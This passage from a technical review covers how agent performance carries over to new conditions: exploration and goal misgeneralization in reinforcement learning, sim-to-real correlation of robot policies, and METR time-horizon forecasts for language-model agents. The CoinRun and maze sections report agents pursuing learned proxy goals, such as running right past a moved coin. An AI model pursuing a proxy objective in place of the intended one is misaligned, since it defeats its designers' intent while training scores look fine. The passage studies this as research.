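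In the experiments of Träuble and colleagues, a frozen vision network produced errors on unfamiliar colors. In the cross-shaped grid, the agent instead learned a bad association because of the states it visited. Returns before and after a color change would look similar in both cases, but more exploration would fix only the failure in the grid.

The Procgen results were much weaker. Weltevrede and colleagues trained a separate agent to seek novelty for up to 200 steps at the start of each episode. Over five seeds, Explore-Go's test return did not differ significantly from PPO's in 11 of the 16 games. It appeared better on BigFish, Plunder and StarPilot, and slightly worse on Chaser and Ninja. The team suspects that the novelty-seeking agent rarely reached interesting new starting points. In the three games where Explore-Go appeared better, other objects move by themselves, so the situation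 changes even if the agent stays still.

The small experiments are therefore better evidence about causes than the Procgen scores are. Each rules out different alternatives:

| Other possible cause | How the researchers checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One agent learned the training task less well | Compared agents with similar final training returns in both grids | Test returns still differed |
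| One network learned better features | Jiang and colleagues used tables without a network | Exploration still mattered |
| One agent had more data | Weltevrede and colleagues discarded the exploring steps | The agent with less data generalized better |
| The algorithms update their estimates differently | Jiang and colleagues tried policy gradient and Sarsa(λ) | This explained part of the difference |
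| The agent never tried the alternatives | Ghosh and colleagues supplied every possible guess in advance | Repeated guessing still failed |

The last row also shows that exploration is not always enough for good generalization. In the clothing task, the agent had complete data about its training pictures but still generalized badly because it had no way to act sensibly when unsure.

### A coin that moves

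Agents can also fail because they pursue the wrong goal, even when their skills generalize. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to collect a coin, the only source of reward. The coin was always beside a wall at the right-hand end of the training levels, but in the test levels they put it at a random place the agent could reach.

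The trained agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The training reward was correct, and the agents had learned to earn it. The training level generator always put the coin at the end, so "go right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward. Scores on the training levels, or on new levels from the same generator, therefore could not distinguish the two goals.

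Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, and distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. By "goal" they mean an objective that would explain the agent's behavior, whether or not the agent represents it. They don't claim that only one objective fits, since an agent that runs right might, for example, be heading for the wall.

To check, they let agents pass through the wall. Agents reached it 114 times and kept going right every time. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward, called the *critic*, gave its highest values just before the wall. In a separate test on 950 images, showing or hiding the coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates. So the critic and the part of the agent that chooses actions had learned different substitutes for the reward they were both trained on.

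The team then trained a series of agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed at random. Goal misgeneralization was most frequent when the coin never moved. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of levels reduced it greatly, and more randomization reduced it further. The team also calculated how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it and reach the end of the level. Even the agents trained only with the coin at the end missed it less often than that, so the coin had some influence on them.

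Agents needed more varied training in a maze than in CoinRun. Agents that had always found cheese in the top right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues widened the region in which the training cheese could appear, from 1 to 16 on their scale. As the region grew, the agents did better when the cheese was placed fully at random, but they kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. The 2% figure for CoinRun therefore can't be used to predict how much variety another task needs.

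Two further tests show that cues other than position can also mislead agents. Agents trained to find a yellow line in a maze were given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, and they chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training reward fitted both "find yellow" and "find the line", so whether this choice was a mistake depends on what the engineers intended.

In the other test, agents earned reward by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. They trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Collecting keys, the substitute goal, was a useful step toward opening chests in training, but it became wasteful when there were more keys than the agents needed.

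### Telling a wrong goal from a lost skill

A low OOD return does not show whether an agent has lost its skill or is using it for the wrong purpose. Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test. They compare how well two descriptions fit the agent's path τ. One description is a mixture of agents that pursue various rewards *R*, and the other is a mixture of fixed rules *d* with no goal:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

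The weights η represent how plausible each reward or rule was beforehand. If the return is low and the path is more likely under the first mixture, the test classifies the failure as goal misgeneralization.

In a small maze, the researchers applied this method to a path that led to the goal's old position. The negative logarithm of the path's probability was 14.1 under the mixture of goal-seekers and 30 under the mixture of fixed rules, so the path was about eight million times as likely under the goal-seekers. For a policy that wandered after its starting point changed, the values were 72 and 69, so the fixed rules fitted better. The method worked here because the researchers could list every possible goal, but they say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

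If engineers already suspect a substitute goal, they can run a simpler check by recording two outcomes for each episode, such as whether the CoinRun agent reached the end of the level and whether it got the coin. An agent that often reaches the end without getting the coin has kept its skill at navigating levels.

Suppose some agents all trained with reward for the coin but differ in how often they can get past the obstacles. Some go for the coin, while others run right and happen to touch a moved coin on, say, 30% of the levels they get through.

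| Chance of getting past the obstacles | Coin at the end, either agent | Coin moved, coin-seeking agent | Coin moved, right-running agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 18% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 24% |
| 95% | 95% | 95% | 28.5% |

On probit axes, the coin-seekers follow a line with slope 1. The right-runners follow a flatter curve, with a slope of 0.36 between the two weakest agents and 0.17 between the two strongest. The pooled agents would scatter widely, but someone who knew which agents had trained with a fixed coin could make good forecasts for each group. The example assumes that moving the coin doesn't change the difficulty of the course. If the coin sometimes lay on a dangerous ledge, the coin-seekers would fall below the diagonal too.

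### When training scores still predict test scores

Exploration and learned goals don't always disrupt the relation between training and test scores. Jiang and colleagues compared these scores across seven PPO-based algorithms on each Procgen game and found a strong correlation in many games. Where the correlation was positive, the points fell almost on a line with a slope of 1. In other games the correlation was negative.

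One of the seven algorithms, PLR, is a special case because it changes how often the agent plays each training level. Jiang and colleagues describe it as actively trying to lower training performance, and it accounts for most of the outliers. The following fits use the scores they report for the other six algorithms, on ordinary axes, in five games that illustrate the range.

| Game | Slope of test score against training score | R² |
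|---|---|---|
| Plunder | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| StarPilot | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Heist | −0.12 | 0.12 |
| Maze | −0.05 | 0.02 |
| Climber | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The fit for Plunder is nearly as close as those for the best classifier benchmarks, although it rests on only six algorithms. Their training scores range widely, from 6.1 to 24.6. In Maze and Heist, the test scores of all six algorithms lie within about one point, so there is little variation for training scores to predict. Jiang and colleagues note that most of the games with negative correlations are either nearly solved or too hard for current methods.

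In Climber, by contrast, PPG alone is responsible for the poor fit, and R² rises from 0 to 0.79 without it. In Plunder, the line fits the other algorithms closely, but EDE and PLR both fall far from it. Given EDE's training score of 8.2, the line predicts a test score of about 7.1, but EDE got 4.9. PLR got 8.7, compared with a predicted 3.2. These two algorithms differ most from the others in what they learn from, since EDE explores by disagreement and PLR selects its training levels. Each has only one point, which isn't enough to tell whether agents trained by either method would form a line of their own.

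These are ID results, and a line that holds across new levels from one generator might not hold when the generator changes. A group of CoinRun agents could follow a perfect line while the coin stayed at the end of the level, but when it moved, some could seek the coin while others kept running right. ID return alone does not show how widely an agent explored or how varied its training environments were, so a plot meant for forecasting should record both for every agent.

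Broader training may make agents' OOD performance more predictable as well as better. If enough training levels have moved coins, running right no longer earns full reward, and agents that all go for the coin but differ in skill can fall on one line again. In the cross-shaped grid, wider training coverage likewise removed the advantage of relying on color. Neither experiment measured scatter around an ID–OOD line, so a tighter line is a prediction from their results. Researchers could test it by training many agents of varying skill at each level of coin randomization, then plotting each agent's success with the coin at the end against its success with the coin moved.

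## Records of robot policies scored in simulation and in reality

Robot engineers often score the same policies in a simulator and on real robots, because real trials are slow and they want to know whether simulated trials would rank the same policies best. Both scores are closed-loop, so if they are correlated, acting in sequence has not eliminated the relation between them.

### Three measures of agreement

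Let $S_i$ be the success rate of policy *i* in the simulator and $R_i$ its success rate on real robots. The *Pearson correlation* measures how closely the points follow a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)(S_i-\bar S)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)^2}}.$$

The Pearson correlation is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line, and its square is the R² of the fitted line. The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the policies' ranks.

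*Mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV) weights a ranking mistake by how much it matters in reality. For each policy, it takes the largest real difference from any policy that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, then averages over all *N* policies:

$$\mathrm{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\; |R_i-R_j|\cdot \mathbf{1}\left[(S_i<S_j)\neq(R_i<R_j)\right].$$

The last factor is 1 if the two orders disagree and 0 if they agree. In this invented example, two simulators each rank one pair of policies in the wrong order.

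| | Real robot | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Policy B | 40% | 35% | 30% |
| Policy C | 50% | 30% | 60% |
| Policy D | 80% | 60% | 35% |
| Pearson correlation | | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| Spearman correlation | | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| MMRV | | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Simulator 1 reverses the order of B and C, which are only 10 points apart in reality. B and C therefore each contribute 0.10, A and D contribute nothing, and the average is 0.05. Simulator 2 reverses the order of C and D, which are 30 points apart, and an engineer who relied on it would deploy a policy that fails half the time. The Spearman correlation is the same for both simulators.

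None of the three measures changes if a simulator lowers every policy's score by the same amount. A forecaster can correct for that by fitting a line, but this requires real scores for at least a few policies.

### From navigation to robot arms

Kadian and colleagues compared simulated and real-world scores for indoor navigation in 2020. The correlation was weak at first but rose when they tuned the simulator. SIMPLER (2024) applied the approach to robot arms and introduced the rank-violation measure. It pastes real photographs behind the simulated objects, which does not work for the moving wrist cameras that most recent policies use.

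In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead rebuilt six real scenes in 3D, each from a short video, so a simulated camera could view them from any angle. The tasks included stacking blocks and putting tape into a container. Their policies are vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They name four policies in the text but list training settings for five.

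Each policy made 50 simulated and 20 real attempts in each scene, scored for partial progress. The Pearson correlation between simulated and real scores averaged 0.9, and the lowest in any scene was 0.81.

Two other measures predicted real performance poorly: the error on recorded actions, which had also predicted driving performance weakly, and the score on LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark. The LIBERO scores are another case of range restriction, because nearly all the policies succeeded there 90% to 95% of the time, while their real results ranged from poor to good.

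At first, the new simulator's correlations were too low to rank the policies accurately. To find out why, Jain and colleagues mixed simulation and reality for one policy on three tasks. Combining real images with simulated physics did not lower the policy's performance, but combining simulated images with real physics lowered it by about 25%.

They therefore trained every policy briefly on about 350 simulated demonstrations from 15 other scenes, to adapt it to the simulator's images. Too much of this training lowered the correlation again.

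The simulated scores also correlated at 0.98 with results from RoboArena, a benchmark that evaluates policies on real robots in many places. This comparison is closer to a test under new conditions, because RoboArena covers far more than the six copied scenes. But it has only four or five points, and Jain and colleagues warn that their simulator leaves out soft objects and complicated contact.

### Policies acting inside generated video

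*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) replaces the physics engine with a *video world model*, a network that predicts the next camera images from earlier ones and the robot's action. The policy responds to the predicted images with a new action, and the model then predicts the images that follow.

The team started this loop from the opening images of real RoboArena episodes and ran eight policies for 30 seconds per run. A vision-language model scored each of the 4,186 runs for progress, from 0 to 5. The policies' scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a Spearman correlation of 0.970 with the real RoboArena results. The correlation rose as the team included more runs.

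At the usual 15 control steps per second for this type of robot, each run lasts about 450 steps. Errors can build up in both the video and the policy's behavior. To limit errors in the video, Jeon and colleagues train the video model partly on its own imperfect predictions, much as DAgger trains a policy in states the policy itself has reached. So one of the closest fits in this literature comes from long chains of dependent decisions.

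### What an average over tasks conceals

Lu, Shen and colleagues (2026) report a correlation of 0.91 between simulated and real success rates in *WorldComposer*. They print every success rate, so the correlation can be examined more closely. They trained four kinds of policy on three tasks: setting out tableware, opening a microwave and folding cloth. They tested each kind in its training conditions, with a new scene, with a new object, and with both. Averaging over the tasks gives 16 points, each based on 300 simulated and 60 real trials.

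Each point compares two networks produced by the same method, one trained on 100 demonstrations per task for the simulated tests and the other on 50 human demonstrations for the real tests. The averages for the easiest and hardest conditions follow.

| Policy | Simulated, training conditions | Simulated, new scene and object | Real, training conditions | Real, new scene and object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
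| ACT | 77% | 18% | 70% | 10% |
| Diffusion Policy | 62% | 24% | 60% | 15% |
| SmolVLA | 77% | 41% | 80% | 45% |
| π₀ | 84% | 52% | 87% | 68% |

ACT and SmolVLA have the same simulated score in training conditions, but the simulated test with a new scene and object predicts which will do better after the change. A simulator that reproduces a shift can therefore be useful even when ID scores are tied.

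A straight line through the 16 points typically misses the average real success rate by about 11 percentage points. Some of this error comes from a difference between policies built on large pretrained models (SmolVLA and π₀) and standard imitation learners (ACT and Diffusion Policy). With a separate line for each group, a simulated success rate of 50% corresponds to about 59% in reality for the first group and 40% for the second. Miller and colleagues found a similar separation between pretrained classifiers and those trained from scratch.

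The averages also hide much larger errors on individual tasks, which partly cancel. With a new scene and object, SmolVLA's simulated success was between 38% and 44% on all three tasks. The real robot opened the microwave 75% of the time, set out the tableware 55% of the time and folded the cloth 5% of the time. Average success was 41% in simulation and 45% on the real robot.

Across all 48 single-task results, the correlation falls from 0.91 to 0.80, and the typical error grows to 19 points. Sampling noise explains only part of that error, because having only 20 real trials per result adds at most about 11 points.

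### The same five policies in six learned simulators

WorldArena, a benchmark for learned simulators, provides five versions of one policy, π₀.₅, trained on 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 100% of the same data. Each version acts inside a learned simulator on 50 tasks, from 10 starting images per task. *BWM* (2026), which introduces one such simulator, reports how well the policies' success rates there correlate with their success rates in RoboTwin, a conventional physics simulator, rather than on a real robot.

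The table adds approximate 95% intervals, calculated with Fisher's method. It converts *r* to a scale on which the error is roughly normal:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad z \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}} .$$

For *r* = 0.978 and *n* = 5 policies, *z* is 2.25 and the margin is 1.39. The interval for *z* runs from 0.86 to 3.64, which corresponds to correlations from 0.70 to 0.999.

| Learned simulator | Correlation with RoboTwin | Approximate 95% interval |
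|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Predict 2.5 | 0.483 | −0.70 to 0.96 |
| IRASim | 0.658 | −0.53 to 0.97 |
| RoboScape | 0.863 | −0.08 to 0.99 |
| WoW | 0.959 | 0.50 to 0.997 |
| BWM | 0.978 | 0.70 to 0.999 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.986 | 0.80 to 0.999 |

BWM's result is compatible with an R² anywhere from 0.49 to almost 1. At the lower end, a forecast for a single policy would be of little use. For the eight policies of Jeon and colleagues, the same formula gives an interval from 0.94 to 0.998. Both intervals are rough, because the formula assumes that policies are sampled at random from a normal population, and a deliberately graded series is not sampled that way.

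The intervals in the table overlap heavily, but all six simulators ran the same policies and were compared with the same reference, so the differences between them may be more reliable than the separate intervals suggest. If the differences are real, how well scores correlate depends on the pair of environments as well as on the policies. Video fidelity is not a reliable guide to which pairs will correlate well. WoW has the lowest overall video-fidelity score of the five simulators that have one, yet its correlation is 0.959.

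A high correlation in one comparison may not carry over to another. *BWM* tests one policy on a real robot and compares its predicted and real success across six tasks. Ctrl-World, the best simulator in the table, had a correlation of only about 0.19 in this test and predicted an average success rate of 79%, when the real rate was 51%.

BWM reached 0.91 in this test, but only in a version trained on data that included failed runs. A version trained only on successful runs reached about 0.16 and predicted an 87% success rate. A video model trained on few failures may show a robot's mistakes as successes.

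### Strong and weak policies are easy to tell apart

WorldArena's five policies should be an easy case for a linear trend, because they differ only in the amount of training data, and varying that amount also moved Miller and colleagues' classifiers along a line. The gap in ability between the weakest and strongest policy also raises the correlation. If the policies were a quarter as far apart but scattered just as much around the line, a correlation of 0.978 would fall to about 0.76. Engineers who have to choose between two good policies face this harder case.

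*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested stronger and more varied policies. It compared five recent vision-language-action models on nine tabletop tasks, using three simulators and a real arm. The tests changed the scene's appearance, the layout, the wording of the instruction or the object handled. Each combination of policy, task and change had 20 simulated trials and 5 real ones.

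The average Pearson correlation with reality was 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.73 for VLA-Arena and 0.79 for REALM. VLA-Arena's average combines very different results. Its ranking of the five policies matched the real-robot ranking exactly when the instructions changed, but had a Spearman correlation of zero with it when the scene's appearance changed.

The policies' ranking on the real robot also depended on the type of change. GR00T N1.7 ranked first when the appearance changed and fourth when the instructions did, and the two rankings have a Spearman correlation of only 0.2. This suggests that a policy's robustness to one shift may be a poor predictor of its robustness to another. Each success rate comes from about 45 real trials, though, so some of the difference between the rankings is probably noise.

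A simulator can also misidentify which change hurts a policy most. Unfamiliar objects reduced performance the most on the real robot, whereas a new layout did in VLA-Arena. Only REALM matched the real robot on both the most harmful change (new objects) and the least harmful (new appearance).

Brief training on simulated demonstrations raised REALM's average Spearman correlation from 0.70 to 0.875. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the simulator became worse than before at showing which changes hurt a policy most, perhaps because the policies had memorized the simulated tasks. The study compared these amounts using the same real results, so ten may have looked best partly because of noise in those results.

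### One policy across many cases

A simulator that ranks policies correctly may still not predict where a given policy will fail. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) paired real and simulated attempts to pick up about 120 objects. The paired scores had a correlation of 0.72 for a policy trained on a single object, and 0.59 for a version of π₀ trained on seven objects and tested from four starting positions.

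When the team left out one of π₀'s four positions, the correlation dropped to about −0.05. That position was harder than the others both in the simulator and in reality, so it had accounted for much of the correlation. Among the remaining cases, simulator scores did not predict the smaller differences in real performance.

The team's method uses simulation without assuming that it is accurate. It averages many simulated scores, then adds the average difference between real and simulated scores in the paired trials:

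$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} S_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(R_i - S_i).$$

Here *n* is the number of paired trials and *N* is the much larger number of additional simulated trials. The second term corrects for a simulator that is too easy or too hard. The method helps only if the differences $R_i - S_i$ vary less than the real scores do. If real and simulated scores have equal variance, their correlation must be above 0.5.

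A more efficient form of this method needed roughly 20% to 25% fewer real trials for an equally precise estimate when the correlation was 0.72 or 0.59, but no fewer when it was −0.05.

### The shifts these records cover

Robot policies that act for hundreds of steps can rank in nearly the same order in simulation as in reality, with roughly the same gaps between their scores. Sequential control therefore does not by itself rule out a regular relation between scores in two settings.

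But the researchers built these simulators to match reality, with the same robot, the same tasks and often copies of the same objects, so the two differ mostly in appearance and in details of the physics. These results do not show what would happen with a different robot body, a much longer job, or people who react to the robot. Except for the tests of Lu and colleagues and the comparisons with RoboArena, they also seldom show whether success in one real place predicts success in another.

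Nearly all of these policies learned by copying demonstrations, many of them from the same large collection of recordings. These similarities may partly explain why their scores fall on one line. The evidence includes almost no agents that learned by trial and error, apart from the policies that Träuble and colleagues ran on a real robot.

A simulator that closely copies a real scene also copies its misleading cues. Agents that have learned different goals, like those in CoinRun, could therefore score similarly to one another both in the simulator and in the real test.

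## Records and forecasts of language-model agents

Language-model agents carry out computer tasks by running commands, reading the output and deciding what to do next. Researchers have recorded the scores of successive generations of agents on the same tasks. Forecasters use these records to predict how agents will do on longer tasks, how later agents will score, and how agents will behave in real use. Few of the records compare ID and OOD scores directly, but every such forecast relies on old results carrying over to new conditions.

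### How METR fits a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) measures agents by their *50% time horizon*, the length of task that an agent completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. The paper uses 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that take people from one second to 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the length of each of these is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. Researchers estimated the lengths of the rest. Each agent tried each task about eight times.

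The team then fits a curve to each agent's results. If *t* is the length of a task, the agent's chance of success is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}} .$$

At *t* = *h* this is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The other parameter, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Putting in *p* = 0.8 and solving for *t* gives the 80% horizon:

$$t_{80} = h \cdot 4^{-1/\beta} .$$

With β = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to β between about 0.8 and 1. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours would therefore have an 80% horizon of only 20 to 30 minutes.

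The gap is this large partly because the time a task takes humans only roughly predicts how hard it is for an agent. Kwa and colleagues note that tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty for AI systems. An agent that can complete some eight-hour tasks fails at some 20-minute ones, so its average success rate declines slowly as tasks get longer.

Agents tend to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73 between them. Shared mistakes also help classifiers' accuracies fall along a line. Among agents, they correlate the errors in the horizons, because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers every agent's horizon. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the trend, in which the horizon doubled about every 207 days from 2019 to 2025, more than the horizon of any one agent.

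### Does the failure rate fall during a task?

A forecaster who needs 99% reliability has to know the shape of the curve far from its 50% point. If the failure rate per minute of human working time is constant, as Ord proposed, the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's measured ratio at 80% was 0.25, close enough to 0.32 given the noise.

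Human results fitted a constant rate less well. People succeeded at about half of the 90-minute tasks and still at more than 20% of the 12-hour ones. A constant rate would leave 0.4% at 12 hours. (Ord gives 6.25%, which is the value for six hours, so the discrepancy is larger than the paper suggests.)

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a common choice for the lifetimes of machine parts:

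$$S(t) = \exp\left[-(t/s)^{\kappa}\right].$$

Here *S* is the chance of success and *s* sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if κ = 1, falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton found that κ was below 1 for every AI system, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for humans. Larger models failed less often overall but did not have lower κ.

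In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted this evidence and abandoned the assumption of a constant hazard rate. An extra parameter always improves the fit, so he was persuaded more by the fact that κ was below 1 for every system.

The next table compares the three curves for a hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of two hours. It uses β = 1 for METR's curve and κ = 0.6 for the Weibull curve.

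| Curve | Success at 30 minutes | At 2 hours | At 8 hours | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 84% | 50% | 6% | 104 seconds |
| METR's curve | 80% | 50% | 20% | 73 seconds |
| Weibull curve | 74% | 50% | 20% | 6 seconds |

METR's curve and the Weibull curve agree at two hours and at eight hours, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 12. Ord estimates a factor of about 20 when the curves are fitted to real data. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven language models and METR's curve for another seven, so the data don't show which one to use. Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain" for this reason.

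### Two groups of tasks

Hamilton warned that task length and difficulty are hard to separate in METR's data, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the failure rate appear to fall. In the invented example below, half of the tasks at every length are easy and half are hard. The agent's failure rate is constant within each task. Its success rate halves with every additional eight hours of length for easy tasks and every additional 30 minutes for hard ones.

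| Human time | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average success | Two runs both succeed | Two runs both succeed, if all tasks were alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 96% | 50% | 73% | 58% | 53% |
| 1 hour | 92% | 25% | 58% | 45% | 34% |
| 2 hours | 84% | 6% | 45% | 36% | 20% |
| 4 hours | 71% | 0.4% | 36% | 25% | 13% |

The average failure rate falls from 42% in the first hour to about 21% over the third and fourth hours combined, but the agent does not become more reliable as it works. The rate falls because nearly all the hard tasks have failed by then, and most of the remaining successes come from easy ones. The average column could be exactly the same if all tasks were alike and the agent did become more reliable.

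Repeated runs can distinguish between the two explanations. If tasks fall into two groups, a task that an agent completes once is probably an easy one, so the agent will probably succeed at it again. The chance that two runs both succeed at a one-hour task is then 45%, the same as the chance that a single run succeeds at a two-hour task. If all tasks were alike, the chance that both runs succeed would be 34%, which is the chance that a single run succeeds at a task of about four and a half hours.

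Zhao's evidence that the failure rate rises as a task goes on comes from this comparison. Hamilton and Ord had inferred that the rate falls. The five strongest agents in METR's older data succeeded in both of two runs of a task about as often as they succeeded in one run of a task 18% to 36% longer. If the failure rate were constant, the longer task would have to be twice as long.

Runs launched together could share faults, which would bias the estimate in this direction, but pairs of runs from separate batches gave the same result. In the main analysis of the newer data, the 95% intervals for nine of the ten strongest agents indicated a rising rate, but none did when Zhao used only tasks whose lengths came from timed human attempts.

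Zhao suggests testing whether errors compound or longer tasks are simply harder by having agents attempt nested versions of one task and measuring how the failure rate changes as the work proceeds. That experiment would help forecasters more than fitting another curve to the existing data.

### Longer tasks and other kinds of work

Even a curve that fits well may not extend to longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian modeled difficulty for AI systems as a flexible function of the time humans take, instead of assuming that it rises linearly with the logarithm of that time. Their curve predicted held-out results better than METR's. It was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes took much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They see no reason why the roughly straight relation found outside the flat stretch should hold for tasks longer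 than METR's.

Forecasts that extend the trend in time also depend on the choice of curve. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to the horizons and found that they matched the data equally well. One, steady exponential growth, reaches a horizon of 125 years between mid-2031 and late 2033. Another, which accelerates, could reach it as early as July 2028.

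Horizons change far more when the kind of work changes. In January, METR (2026) reported that they were fairly similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight.

Such a drop need not destroy a linear trend. METR's curve can be rewritten as

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,(\ln h - \ln t).$$

The left side is the *logit*, a scale that stretches probabilities much as the probit scale does. If all agents share the same β and a new domain divides every horizon by the same factor *c*, every agent's logit falls by β ln *c*, so the agents lie on a line with slope 1 on logit axes. With β = 1 and *c* = 50, an agent with 80% success falls to 7% and one with 95% falls to 28%. A forecaster could find *c* by testing one agent in the new domain and apply it to the others.

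However, the factor would have to be nearly the same for all agents. If it were 40 for one agent and 100 for another, and both succeeded 95% of the time in the old domain, they would succeed 32% and 16% of the time in the new one.

Some evidence supports a common factor when the domain stays close to software. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features of "messy" real work, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on less messy tasks of the same length, but their scores improved at a similar pace on both.

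Kwa and colleagues found a less favorable comparison when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs and feature requests from open-source software. Horizons doubled in about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with about 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from the same period. If both figures are right, the ratio between the two horizons changed as agents improved. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the discrepancy comes from the time estimates for the easier SWE-bench tasks, because the experts who made them assumed an experienced maintainer would do the work.

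How long a task takes depends heavily on which person does it. On a small set of METR's own programming jobs, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents' results matched the contractors' times, so an employer who judged tasks by the maintainers' times would expect too much of the agents.

In some domains, the time a task takes humans may barely predict whether an agent succeeds at it. Nguyen and Fithian cite work that found a weak relation in video understanding and across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A time horizon would be a poor basis for forecasts on such tasks, but another measure of difficulty might work.

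In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks differ from real work in ways that METR itself lists. A program can score all of them, none involves other agents, and very few penalize mistakes. The last difference matters for compounding errors. Most of METR's tasks are recoverable, in Ross and colleagues' sense, but a real job in which one wrong command deletes a customer's data is not. An agent's record on METR's tasks is therefore little evidence of how it would perform in such a job.

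Newer evidence supports part of the objection. On 20 November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes longer and more open-ended tasks than before. Agents kept improving quickly on tasks where a program can check the answer, but did worse on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

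In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data on OpenAI's and Google's internal use of AI that horizons there are much shorter than the benchmark trend, and that the gap is growing. He reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Four months is a short record, and companies choose which tasks to give their agents. But if the gap is growing, neither the benchmark horizons nor their rate of improvement carries over to daily work.

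### Forecasting scores from release dates

Success rates on a benchmark can also be forecast without task lengths. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the scores of the best models at a given date. Their preferred method has two steps:

$$\text{rating} = c \cdot \text{date} + d, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a \cdot \text{rating} + b)}} .$$

The rating is an Elo score from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one. The second step is related to the classifiers' linear trend because it makes the logit of one score a linear function of another measure of performance.

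They tested six methods on 38 models by fitting each method to the older models and using it to predict the newer ones. The next table gives the typical error for the best models, in percentage points.

| Intermediate measure | Starting from release date | Starting from training compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Main factor behind scores on several benchmarks | 8.2 | 10.5 |

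The method in the last row did best from either starting point, but it requires every model's scores on many benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues therefore used release dates and ratings, which are public for nearly all leading models.

The backtest gives little evidence about how well the method predicts agents a year ahead. Its six benchmarks consist of questions and instructions that a model answers in a single response, while the forecasts were for agents that act over many steps. Some of the test periods were also as short as two months.

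Pimpale and colleagues forecast that in January 2026, agents with a simple *scaffold*, the software that lets a model run commands and edit files, would solve 54% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. They forecast 87% for the best agents, with scaffolds tuned to the benchmark. The choice of scaffold already mattered, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with their simple scaffold and 62% with the best public one.

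In November 2025 Anthropic reported 80.9% for its model Claude Opus 4.5, so the 87% forecast was about six points too high, a smaller error than was typical in the backtest. The lower forecast is harder to judge because Anthropic's setup differed from the one Pimpale and colleagues used, but the 27-point gap suggests that it was far too low. They had warned that this could happen because their method did not account for models that reason at length before answering, which were then new.

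In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these problems had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, and leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

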